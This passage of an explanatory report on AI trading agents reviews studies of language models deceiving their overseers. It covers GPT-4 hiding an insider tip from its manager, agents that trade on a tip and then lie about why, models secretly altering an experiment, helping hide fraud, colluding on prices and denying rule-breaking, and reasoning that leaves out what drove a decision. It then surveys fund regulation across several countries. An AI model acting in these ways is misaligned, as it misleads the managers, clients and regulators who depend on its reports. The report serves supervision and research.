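Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises a different objection, that the prompt supplied both the role and the goal, so GPT-4 may have been playing a dishonest character without any aim of its own to deceive, like a person reading from a misleading script. He adds that GPT-4 chose its words partly at random, and that a model can produce a false answer by chance even when the true one is more probable. In his own tests on other questions, about a fifth of the sampled answers were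 false wherever the settings allowed false answers, which is too few to explain a 78% rate of misleading reports.

Shkolnikov then reran part of the scenario on two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured which answer each favoured before any random choice. When Amy did not already know about the tip, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen. Random errors would not depend on what Amy knew. But the effect depended heavily on wording, and it almost disappeared in Qwen when he phrased the question negatively. Giving the models an explicit strategy of concealment had a larger effect than giving them only a reason to conceal, by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen.

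These results don't show whether a model can have a deceptive aim of its own. A fund doesn't need to know, because it writes the role and the profit target into its own prompts, and Amy would be just as misinformed if GPT-4 was playing a part as if it was scheming.

### The same test on later models

GPT-4 is now an old model. The largest rerun of the scenario, *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families under four kinds of instruction, from ethical to ruthless. It ran each combination of model and instruction 100 times with a single agent and 100 times with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the third decided and reported. Another model classified the results, and a person who checked 700 of the runs agreed with it every time.

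| Condition | Single agent traded on the tip | Of those, misreported why | Of those, kept to the story when asked | Team traded on the tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm and the agent may not survive a missed target | 41.5% | 90.4% | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| Regulators likely to notice | 22.1% | 89.3% | 96.6% | 61.5% |
| Regulators unlikely to notice | 45.4% | 88.2% | 95.8% | 67.5% |
| Agent had first refused on ethical grounds | 33.1% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 59.7% |
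| Agent had first refused for fear of punishment | 35.0% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 57.0% |
| All | 35.4% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |

A high risk of discovery halved how often single agents traded but barely changed how often they misreported the reason. Agents that had just rejected the tip in writing as unethical still traded on it in a third of runs, almost as often as those that had cited only the risk of punishment.

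Instructions worked much better on single agents than on teams. When the firm's survival was threatened, single agents given ethical instructions traded on the tip in 10% of runs, while teams given the same instructions did so in 91%. The agent that places the order in a team may treat a colleague's recommendation as permission. This is a reason to test designs such as Ang and colleagues' 44-agent portfolio as a whole, since agents that behave well alone may not do so in a team.

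Further training can reduce this behaviour. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, and then had each learn from a small model with similar training. The share of all runs in which a single agent traded, misreported and stood by its false report fell from 31% to 6%. For teams, it fell from 62% to 15%.

### Has the behaviour become rarer?

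Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full scenario on the leading closed models of 2026, which are well ahead of the models that Onyame and colleagues used. Results from other tests are mixed.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence of improvement. The leading models passed at least 93% of its tests on resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct, while open models resisted the pressure 75% of the time. In July 2026 Apollo Research wrote that visible misbehaviour was declining in leading models, but asked whether the models were becoming better aligned or just better at doing what they believed their graders rewarded.

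*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a deliberate search for failures. In one scenario, agents at an AI laboratory had to run an experiment they disagreed with. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered it in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did something similar in one. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs. In the transcript the researchers describe most fully, Gemini admitted the change when the project leader asked directly. GPT-4 seldom made such admissions when asked directly in 2023. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, so it could behave differently outside one.

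Financial tests are less encouraging. In a simulated fraud from the same study, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors, though it later refused to falsify board minutes. In another run, it warned the investors against the founder's wishes. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models instructed to protect a company's profits. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments. The four that resisted were Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2. Some of these are fairly old, so resistance was not limited to recent models.

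Newer models colluded more often than older ones in a simulated auction described in *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*. Another model judged that Grok 4 had colluded seriously in 75% of games, compared with 19% for Grok 3 Beta, and o3 in 51%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. More capable models may be better at coordinating. The test measured collusion and did not ask the agents to explain themselves.

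Researchers disagree about the effect of pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) raised agents' targets in steps. Once no lawful decision could meet the target, seven of eight models went from full compliance to breaking the rule in 90% to 100% of decisions. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested falling revenue, a much weaker pressure than an impossible target, and found no detectable rise in misleading messages, although its margin of error was wide enough to include a doubling of the odds. Models also differ in how well they follow an instruction to resist pressure. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), such an instruction kept Qwen 3.5 Flash fully compliant when an employee pleaded urgency, but with the same instruction Llama 4 Maverick complied with the rule only 25% of the time.

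Newer models also still make false denials. The UK's AI Security Institute ran each of five leading models 475 times on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.4 broke or tried to break the rules in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, and most of the models would not admit it afterwards. The leading models of 2026 are probably much less likely than GPT-4 to give in to this kind of pressure, but a fund can't assume they will report it accurately when they do.

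### What written reasoning leaves out

Some funds plan to use a model's written reasoning to supervise it, as Bridgewater does with its reasoning traces. The 2023 experiment gives this approach some support, because GPT-4's reasoning sometimes contained the plan that its report to Amy concealed.

Later studies have measured this difference. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open reasoning models questions with a misleading hint, then examined 10,506 cases in which the hint influenced the answer.

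| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In its reasoning and its final answer | 32.4% |
| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in its final answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The final answer therefore omitted the hint in 67% of cases, and the reasoning omitted it in 12%. If the same rates held for 100 trades influenced by an improper tip, the explanations sent to a manager would mention the tip for about 33 trades, and the reasoning would mention it for about 88. Nobody has shown that these rates apply to trades. The study also counted keywords, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that the hint decided its answer.

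The gap between what models mention in their reasoning and in their answers varies by model. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in its reasoning 93% of the time but never in its answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned them 97.8% of the time in its reasoning and 5.3% in its answers. Models were less open about hints involving social pressure than about those involving breaking a rule. A fund that changes its model may therefore change how much its explanations reveal, even if returns stay the same.

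Asking the model later provides even weaker evidence, because it writes a new text that may not describe the original decision. Shkolnikov showed this by telling models to choose a number secretly and reply only that they had done so. When he asked for the number, the answers were spread over all ten options, although every run had been identical up to that point, so there had been no particular number for the model to remember. A trading agent that explains on Friday why it bought a share on Monday may likewise be producing a plausible reason it did not have at the time. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) also distinguishes a reason that sounds convincing from one that reflects how the model reached its decision.

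Training can widen the gap between a trading model's stated reasons and its actual ones. Some developers reward these models for well-structured investment arguments or for returns. In their survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the reward shapes the written reasoning, so it no longer records how the model decided. They treat an agent's explanation as a claim to test.

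### Trades, information and explanations

A supervisor can test such a claim by keeping three records apart.

| Record | Source | In the GPT-4 scenario | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | Broker and exchange | GPT-4 bought the tipped shares | Why it bought them |
| Information received | Logs of messages, data and tool results | The tip arrived before the order | Whether the tip affected the decision |
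| Explanation given | The model's reasoning and reports | The report left out the tip | Whether the explanation is true |

GPT-4 had the tip, bought the shares, and did not mention the tip in its report. Comparing the tip, the trade and the report would have exposed the problem without anyone having to work out why GPT-4 acted as it did. A program that checks orders against portfolio limits would have let the trade through unless the company was on a list of forbidden shares.

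The comparison works only if the agent can't edit the first two records. Ren and colleagues give an invented example in which an agent believes it has bought 3,000 Nvidia shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800. On the first day, the agent also stores a belief based on a false headline, and it acts on that belief on the third and fifth days. A log of the fifth day's news would not show why the agent placed that day's order, so the fund also has to record what enters the agent's memory and which orders draw on it.

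An agent that buys shares after receiving a tip might have bought them anyway. A firm can investigate whether the tip caused the trade by rerunning the decision with and without the tip. The firm needs more than one rerun of each, because leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time in tests that Ren and colleagues cite. If the agent bought the shares in 15 of 20 reruns with the tip and in one of 20 without it, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. As in the K1 dispute, the reruns require the original version of the model, which the vendor may have replaced.

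Explanations are more useful when each statement points to something a reviewer can check. Xia and colleagues recommend that a model explaining a trade cite the order number and a fingerprint of the market data at that moment. If the model writes that it waited because the gap between buying and selling prices was wide, an auditor can look up the gap in that data. This catches false statements about the market but not an omitted tip, so the log of information the model received has to be complete.

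*ReguSim* (2026), a simulated market with built-in trading rules, separates an agent's stated reasoning from the order it attempts, what the controls block and what a monitor can see. Ren and colleagues report that agents could cite the rules and sound compliant while submitting orders that broke them. Language models that monitored the trading also did worse than a simpler detector trained on the same evidence, so a second model is not yet a substitute for good records.

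Ren and colleagues looked for trading-agent studies that logged five things: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link between each order and its purpose, the model version and any human intervention. The most any study logged was three. Reasoning was among the records kept most often, while records from outside the agent's control, such as broker statements, were among the rarest.

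## What regulators require when an AI system makes investment decisions

If the law requires a person to make investment decisions, a fund that lets an AI system make them breaks the law, even if it records everything the system buys. In Canada, regulators' staff think an AI system cannot yet replace the registered person who decides for clients. The United States and the European Union do not require a person to make the decision, and they hold the firm responsible whether a person or a program picks the investments.

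Statutes and rules bind firms, but much of what regulators have published about AI is guidance or proposals, which do not. In guidance, a regulator explains how it reads existing law. A firm may disagree, but it may then have to defend its own reading to an examiner or a court.

| Place | May an AI system decide alone? | What must clients learn about it? | Main text and its status |
|---|---|---|---|
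| Canada | Only narrow decisions, in staff's view | Any use that may directly affect the service, and the risks | Staff Notice 11-348 (2024), guidance |
| United States | No AI-specific ban | Material facts | General duties, binding; no AI-specific rule |
| European Union | No ban, but the firm must ensure suitability | AI's role in decisions, for retail clients | General rules, binding; ESMA statement (2024), guidance |
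| United Kingdom | No AI-specific ban | Nothing specific to AI | General rules and senior managers' duties, binding |
| Hong Kong | A person must review a language model's advice | That AI produced it and it may be wrong | Circular (2024), guidance |
| India | No ban, but the firm is solely responsible for the output | The extent of AI use in investment advice | Regulations (2024 and 2025), binding |

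### How much an AI system may decide in Canada

Canada registers both the firms that manage money and the individuals who do it for them. An advising representative has to meet proficiency standards and is responsible for the investment decisions made for clients. Staff Notice 11-348, from the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA, 2024), the council of provincial and territorial regulators, discusses how AI fits into this system. The notice creates no new legal requirements, but its guidance becomes stricter as the AI takes over more of the work.

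| The AI system's task | Staff's view |
|---|---|
| Executing trades | Acceptable if a person can monitor it and correct errors in time |
| Research and forecasts | Not "inherently problematic" if a registered person makes the decision |
| Decisions within narrow limits, such as rebalancing | Possible for clients' accounts if the system is highly explainable |
| Choosing assets and securities at its own discretion | Not yet a substitute for the registered decision-maker |

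Rebalancing is an example of what staff mean by narrow limits. Suppose a person decides that a client's portfolio should hold 60% shares and 40% bonds, and rising share prices move it to 64% and 36%. A program that sells $4 of shares for every $100 in the portfolio, to return shares to 60%, is carrying out that person's decision. If the program could also change the 60% target, it would have decision authority.

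Staff write that a firm using an AI system for full portfolio management would find it "challenging" to show that it complied with the law. They also say they do not believe an AI system can replace an advising representative and still consistently meet requirements such as suitability, which means that an investment fits the client's circumstances and goals.

Their objection is partly about explainability. A firm that can't explain a trade may be unable to show that it understood and controlled the decision, and regulators would struggle to review it. CSA staff want firms to use the most explainable system feasible for the task, but they accept that a firm may have to study how inputs affect outputs instead of looking inside the model. For example, a firm could double one company's debt figure, rerun the decision, and see whether the model still buys the shares. The notice has no test for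 how much explainability is enough.

Staff limited their view to AI as it stood in December 2024, and the systems have improved a great deal since. A model that picks better shares would weaken their argument about competence but not their argument about explanation. In the CSA's *2025-2026 Year in Review* (2026), which covers the period to the end of June 2026, the regulators say they are still assessing where existing rules are clear enough and where they need more guidance or a different approach. The 2024 notice is therefore still the best statement of their position.

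The notice isn't law, but a Canadian manager would find it hard to ignore. A firm has to tell its regulator if it plans to use AI in a way that may directly affect its services to clients, and staff may recommend special conditions on its registration. Staff also expect a firm to consult them well before it introduces even limited automated decision-making. A firm that rents a model may outsource support work such as data processing, but it must still judge for itself whether a trade suits a client.

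### What Canadian funds must tell investors

Firms should clearly tell clients about any AI use that may directly affect the service, and about its risks. The CSA notice gives more detail on funds sold to the public. If a fund uses AI to pursue its objectives, its offering documents should say what the manager means by "AI" and explain its role in managing the portfolio. They should also cover risks particular to AI, such as model drift, in which a model gets worse as markets diverge from its training data.

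In Canada, a public fund that markets AI as a material investment strategy has to include it in its investment objective. An existing fund needs its investors' approval to change its objective in this way, so a fund that replaced its traders with an AI system could need a vote. These rules would not have applied to BlueCrest, which ran a private fund.

Public funds in Canada must also have an independent review committee, and the manager must refer conflicts of interest to it. The committee could therefore examine a conflict like BlueCrest's, over traders' pay, before a manager replaced its traders with a program.

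AIEQ, which tracks an index built from an AI model's picks and calls its approach passive, would probably have trouble calling itself an index fund in Canada. Regulatory staff there say an index should follow published rules, leave no room for material discretion and be transparent about how it chooses its members. A fund that tracks an index that fails these tests is using an active strategy and can't market itself as an index fund. AIEQ's prospectus gives the caps and the monthly timetable, but a reader couldn't use it to work out why the model prefers American Express to Visa.

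Ontario's regulator has surveyed registered firms about their use of AI and chosen some for a further compliance review, according to BLG's *Navigating the next turn* (2026). It also plans a national review of marketing, which will help it decide whether firms need new guidance. Quebec has gone further by issuing a guideline on the use of AI, which takes effect in May 2027 (Décary-Kostiw, Morisset and Godbout, *Quebec's AMF Issues Guideline on the Use of AI for Financial Institutions*, 2026). The guideline covers insurers, deposit institutions, trust companies and financial cooperatives, but not fund managers.

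### The United States relies on general duties

No SEC rule limits how much an investment model may decide. The agency came closest to a rule on AI in July 2023, when it proposed requirements for brokers and advisers that use predictive data analytics. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the proposal aimed to stop firms from using such technology to steer investors' behaviour in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investor. An example would be an app that nudges customers to trade more often because the firm earns money on each trade.

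The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency will not issue final rules and would need to make a new proposal before adopting any. The withdrawal has little effect on who may choose a fund's holdings, because the proposal dealt with conflicts of interest. A model that chose investments poorly could have met the proposal's aims if it had no such conflict.

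The same notice ended a 2022 proposal on outsourcing by advisers (Ropes & Gray, 2025). That proposal might have mattered more to a fund that rents its model, because it would have set minimum steps for checking and monitoring outside providers. A fiduciary must still supervise its vendors, but it decides for itself how to do that.

SEC examiners can look into a firm's use of AI without a new rule. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026), which applied to the year that ended on 30 September 2026, include a notice that they have no legal force and create no new obligations. Goodwin (2025) saw growing attention to AI in them. In *Observations on the SEC's 2026 Examination Priorities*, Tang and Schmieder (2025) noted that staff had dropped two earlier topics, Marketing Rule violations and Form ADV disclosures. Advisers make most of their claims about AI in advertisements and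 on that form. The rules for both still apply, however, and the accuracy of AI claims stayed on the list.

During 2026 the SEC worked through examinations and informal statements:

- In July it created a post that covers both AI and examinations, which Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, read as a possible sign of more Marketing Rule enforcement.
- In October the head of its investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).
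- By November examiners were reportedly asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026).

Many firms would struggle to answer such questions. Shaw (2026) reports in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few advisory firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI. But training and supervising staff matters most when people use AI as a tool, and the answers would not show whether a model, rather than a person, makes the investment decisions.

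Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC's chairman for the agency's position on AI agents that advise and trade for customers of retail brokers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Their letter does not change any firm's duties.

### The EU and the UK

EU law has allowed computers to manage clients' portfolios since before the current AI systems existed. Under a binding 2017 regulation that supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm that uses an automated system remains fully responsible for judging whether its advice or trades suit the client.

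ESMA's May 2024 public statement explains how existing law applies to AI. A firm's management body is responsible for the firm's decisions whether people or AI tools make them, and the firm should be open with clients about AI's role in investment decisions. The statement is guidance on services for retail clients, such as managing an individual's portfolio. Separate laws govern the running of funds. ESMA's 2025 study of the wording in fund documents improved the information available about funds but did not create new duties for them.

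The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest requirements apply only to uses classed as high-risk. In finance, these are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, not managing portfolios. A bank that uses a model to decide on €5,000 loans therefore has heavier AI-specific duties than a manager that uses one to run a €5 billion fund. This difference makes more sense if the purpose is to protect people from being unfairly denied loans or insurance than if it is to prevent large losses. The Act also requires firms to tell people when they are talking to a machine, which covers a fund's chatbot but not a model that only sends orders.

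The UK relies on rules that hold individual managers accountable. Each senior manager at a regulated firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the FCA can take action against the manager personally, but it must show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee called this kind of approach too passive and asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on what senior managers must do about AI.

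If Two Sigma's open database had belonged to a UK firm, the FCA could have examined personal responsibility by asking which senior manager was in charge of the database, when that manager heard the staff's warnings and what the manager did next.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a model fails in a way nobody foresaw. A manager who tested the model, monitored it and set sensible limits has probably taken reasonable steps, even if clients lost a lot of money. Punishing such a manager would encourage firms to assign responsibility for the model to whoever was least able to refuse it.

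### Hong Kong, India and IOSCO

In November 2024, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on generative AI language models that treats investment advice, recommendations and research for clients as high-risk uses. A person should check the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client, and the firm should warn clients that they are dealing with AI and that it may be wrong. The circular covers only language models, so it excludes statistical programs that score shares. It is less clear how it applies to a language model that picks a fund's holdings without communicating with clients.

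In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) adopted binding rules that make the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of the AI tools they rely on, whether they built the tools or bought them. A manager in a dispute like the one over K1 would therefore find it hard to blame the developer when answering to SEBI, though it could still sue the developer under their contract. Separate rules require investment advisers to tell clients how extensively they use AI.

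The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are the world's securities regulators, cannot bind firms. In 2021 it advised its members to consider requiring firms to name senior managers responsible for overseeing AI and to disclose meaningful information where AI affects clients' results. It consulted again on AI's uses and risks in March 2025.

These rules all assume that the firm chose the AI system. Customers can now connect their own AI agents to their brokerage accounts, and the broker may know nothing about it. According to *Who answers for an AI trade that goes wrong* (Friesen, 2026), the investor advocacy group FAIR Canada argues that the brokerage should still be responsible for what AI does on its platform. Brokers can refuse unusual orders and cap losses, which supports the group's view. But if brokers have to pay for losses caused by customers'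 faulty agents, they may ban all customer agents.

### One fund under three sets of rules

Suppose a manager wants to launch a $400 million fund for the public and advertise that "AI chooses every holding". An AI system chooses the holdings from 500 large companies and sends orders every day. People have capped each holding at 5% and banned borrowing. They can switch the system off, but nobody approves individual trades.

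In Canada, the manager would probably have to redesign the fund. A 5% cap still lets the system pick any 20 of the 500 companies, which is much more freedom than rebalancing to a preset target. Regulatory staff would therefore most likely see it as full portfolio management. The manager could have an advising representative make the final decisions, with the system's picks as one input. If the system proposed 60 trades a day, considering each for five minutes would take the representative five hours. The planned slogan would also be false, because a person would be choosing the holdings. The manager could instead insist on the original design, since the notice isn't law, but would have to persuade the same staff who review its registration.

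In the United States, the manager could launch the fund as planned without SEC approval of the model, but would still have a fiduciary duty to test and monitor the system. The prospectus would need to describe the strategy and its risks and name the portfolio managers, here the people who set the program's limits and watch it. If staff overrode the program even once, the slogan could become false.

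In the EU, the fund could probably launch as a UCITS. UCITS rules make the management company's senior managers responsible for carrying out the investment policy and overseeing the approval of strategies, but do not require a person to choose each share. The system would not be high-risk under the AI Act. If the firm also used the system to manage individual clients' accounts, it would have to check that the portfolio suited each client, and ESMA would expect the firm to explain what the AI does.

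The same system can therefore be lawful in Boston and Dublin but unacceptable to regulators' staff in Toronto. Canadian investors get a registered person who must think about the trades. They may also pay for that person's time and lose some of the return if that person rejects good trades more often than bad ones.

### The dispute over specific AI disclosure

Members of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency on behalf of investors, complained of a "lack of consistency" in what companies disclose about AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee recommended that companies define AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report material uses both inside the business and in products for consumers. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025)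 record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the idea the same day because companies already have to report AI's effects if they are material, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). Nelson Mullins reports that he said investors could rely on "our current principles-based rules". The recommendation does not bind the SEC. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) proposes adding the guidance to items in Regulation S-K, which mainly covers operating companies, so the change would do little for fund investors. Bridgewater instead describes its use of AI on Form ADV, and AIEQ in a fund prospectus.

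Atkins's argument is strongest for the funds that rely most on AI. If a model picks every holding, any reasonable investor would want to know, so the manager already has to disclose it. A special rule would only add a standard paragraph that lawyers would copy from one fund to the next.

His argument is weaker on the details. An investor may also want to know how often people overrule the model, who can stop it, and whether it has changed since last year. The manager initially decides whether those facts are material, and has reasons to conclude they are not. A rule requiring managers to say whether an AI system currently makes the investment decisions would also leave less room for wording like Bridgewater's "may utilize".

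Of the 60 large companies in Canada's TSX 60 index, 93% named AI as a significant risk in 2026, up from 75% a year earlier, according to IVADO's *Corporate AI Governance* (2026). The share that reported direct board oversight rose from 58% to 87%, but few companies gave details of what they had done about the risk. Canada has no clear national standard on the subject, so companies evidently produce boilerplate even without a rule, though this doesn't show that a rule would improve their disclosures.

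There is less evidence about funds. In the year to March 2025, Ontario's regulator checked fund documents for misleading AI claims and found 15 issuers that mentioned AI or related terms. Most were referring to AI companies they invested in. The regulator found no misleading use of the terms and no fund that used AI to manage its portfolio, according to Investment Executive's *Funds compliant on AI claims*. BLG (2025) gives the same account and adds that the regulator will keep monitoring such claims.

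This is reassuring about Ontario's funds at the time, but the reviewers found no AI-run funds, so it is little evidence of how well such funds describe themselves. Fifteen issuers is also a small sample for judging other markets. If one in ten such issuers made misleading claims, a random group of 15 would include none of them about a fifth of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). The ESMA researchers' larger study of EU funds compared returns and flows, and did not test whether investors understood the disclosures or made better decisions after reading them.

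A rule is less likely to produce boilerplate such as "We may use AI, which can make errors" if it requires facts that differ between funds. For example, a fund might report that its model proposed 800 trades last year, that staff changed 12 of them, and that the head of risk switched the model off for two days in April. These numbers can still mislead, because staff who dislike the bank shares the model picks could lower the limit on banks to zero instead of rejecting 40 purchases, and then report no rejections. A useful rule would therefore have to cover changes to the limits and to the model as well as rejected trades.

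Managers can fairly object that publishing details of their AI systems would help competitors or confuse ordinary investors, but they could instead report those details to the regulator in confidence. India took this approach in 2019, when its securities regulator, SEBI, told mutual fund managers to report the AI and machine-learning systems they used. The regulator can then compare funds and spot claims that don't match the reports, but investors depend on it to read the reports and act on them.
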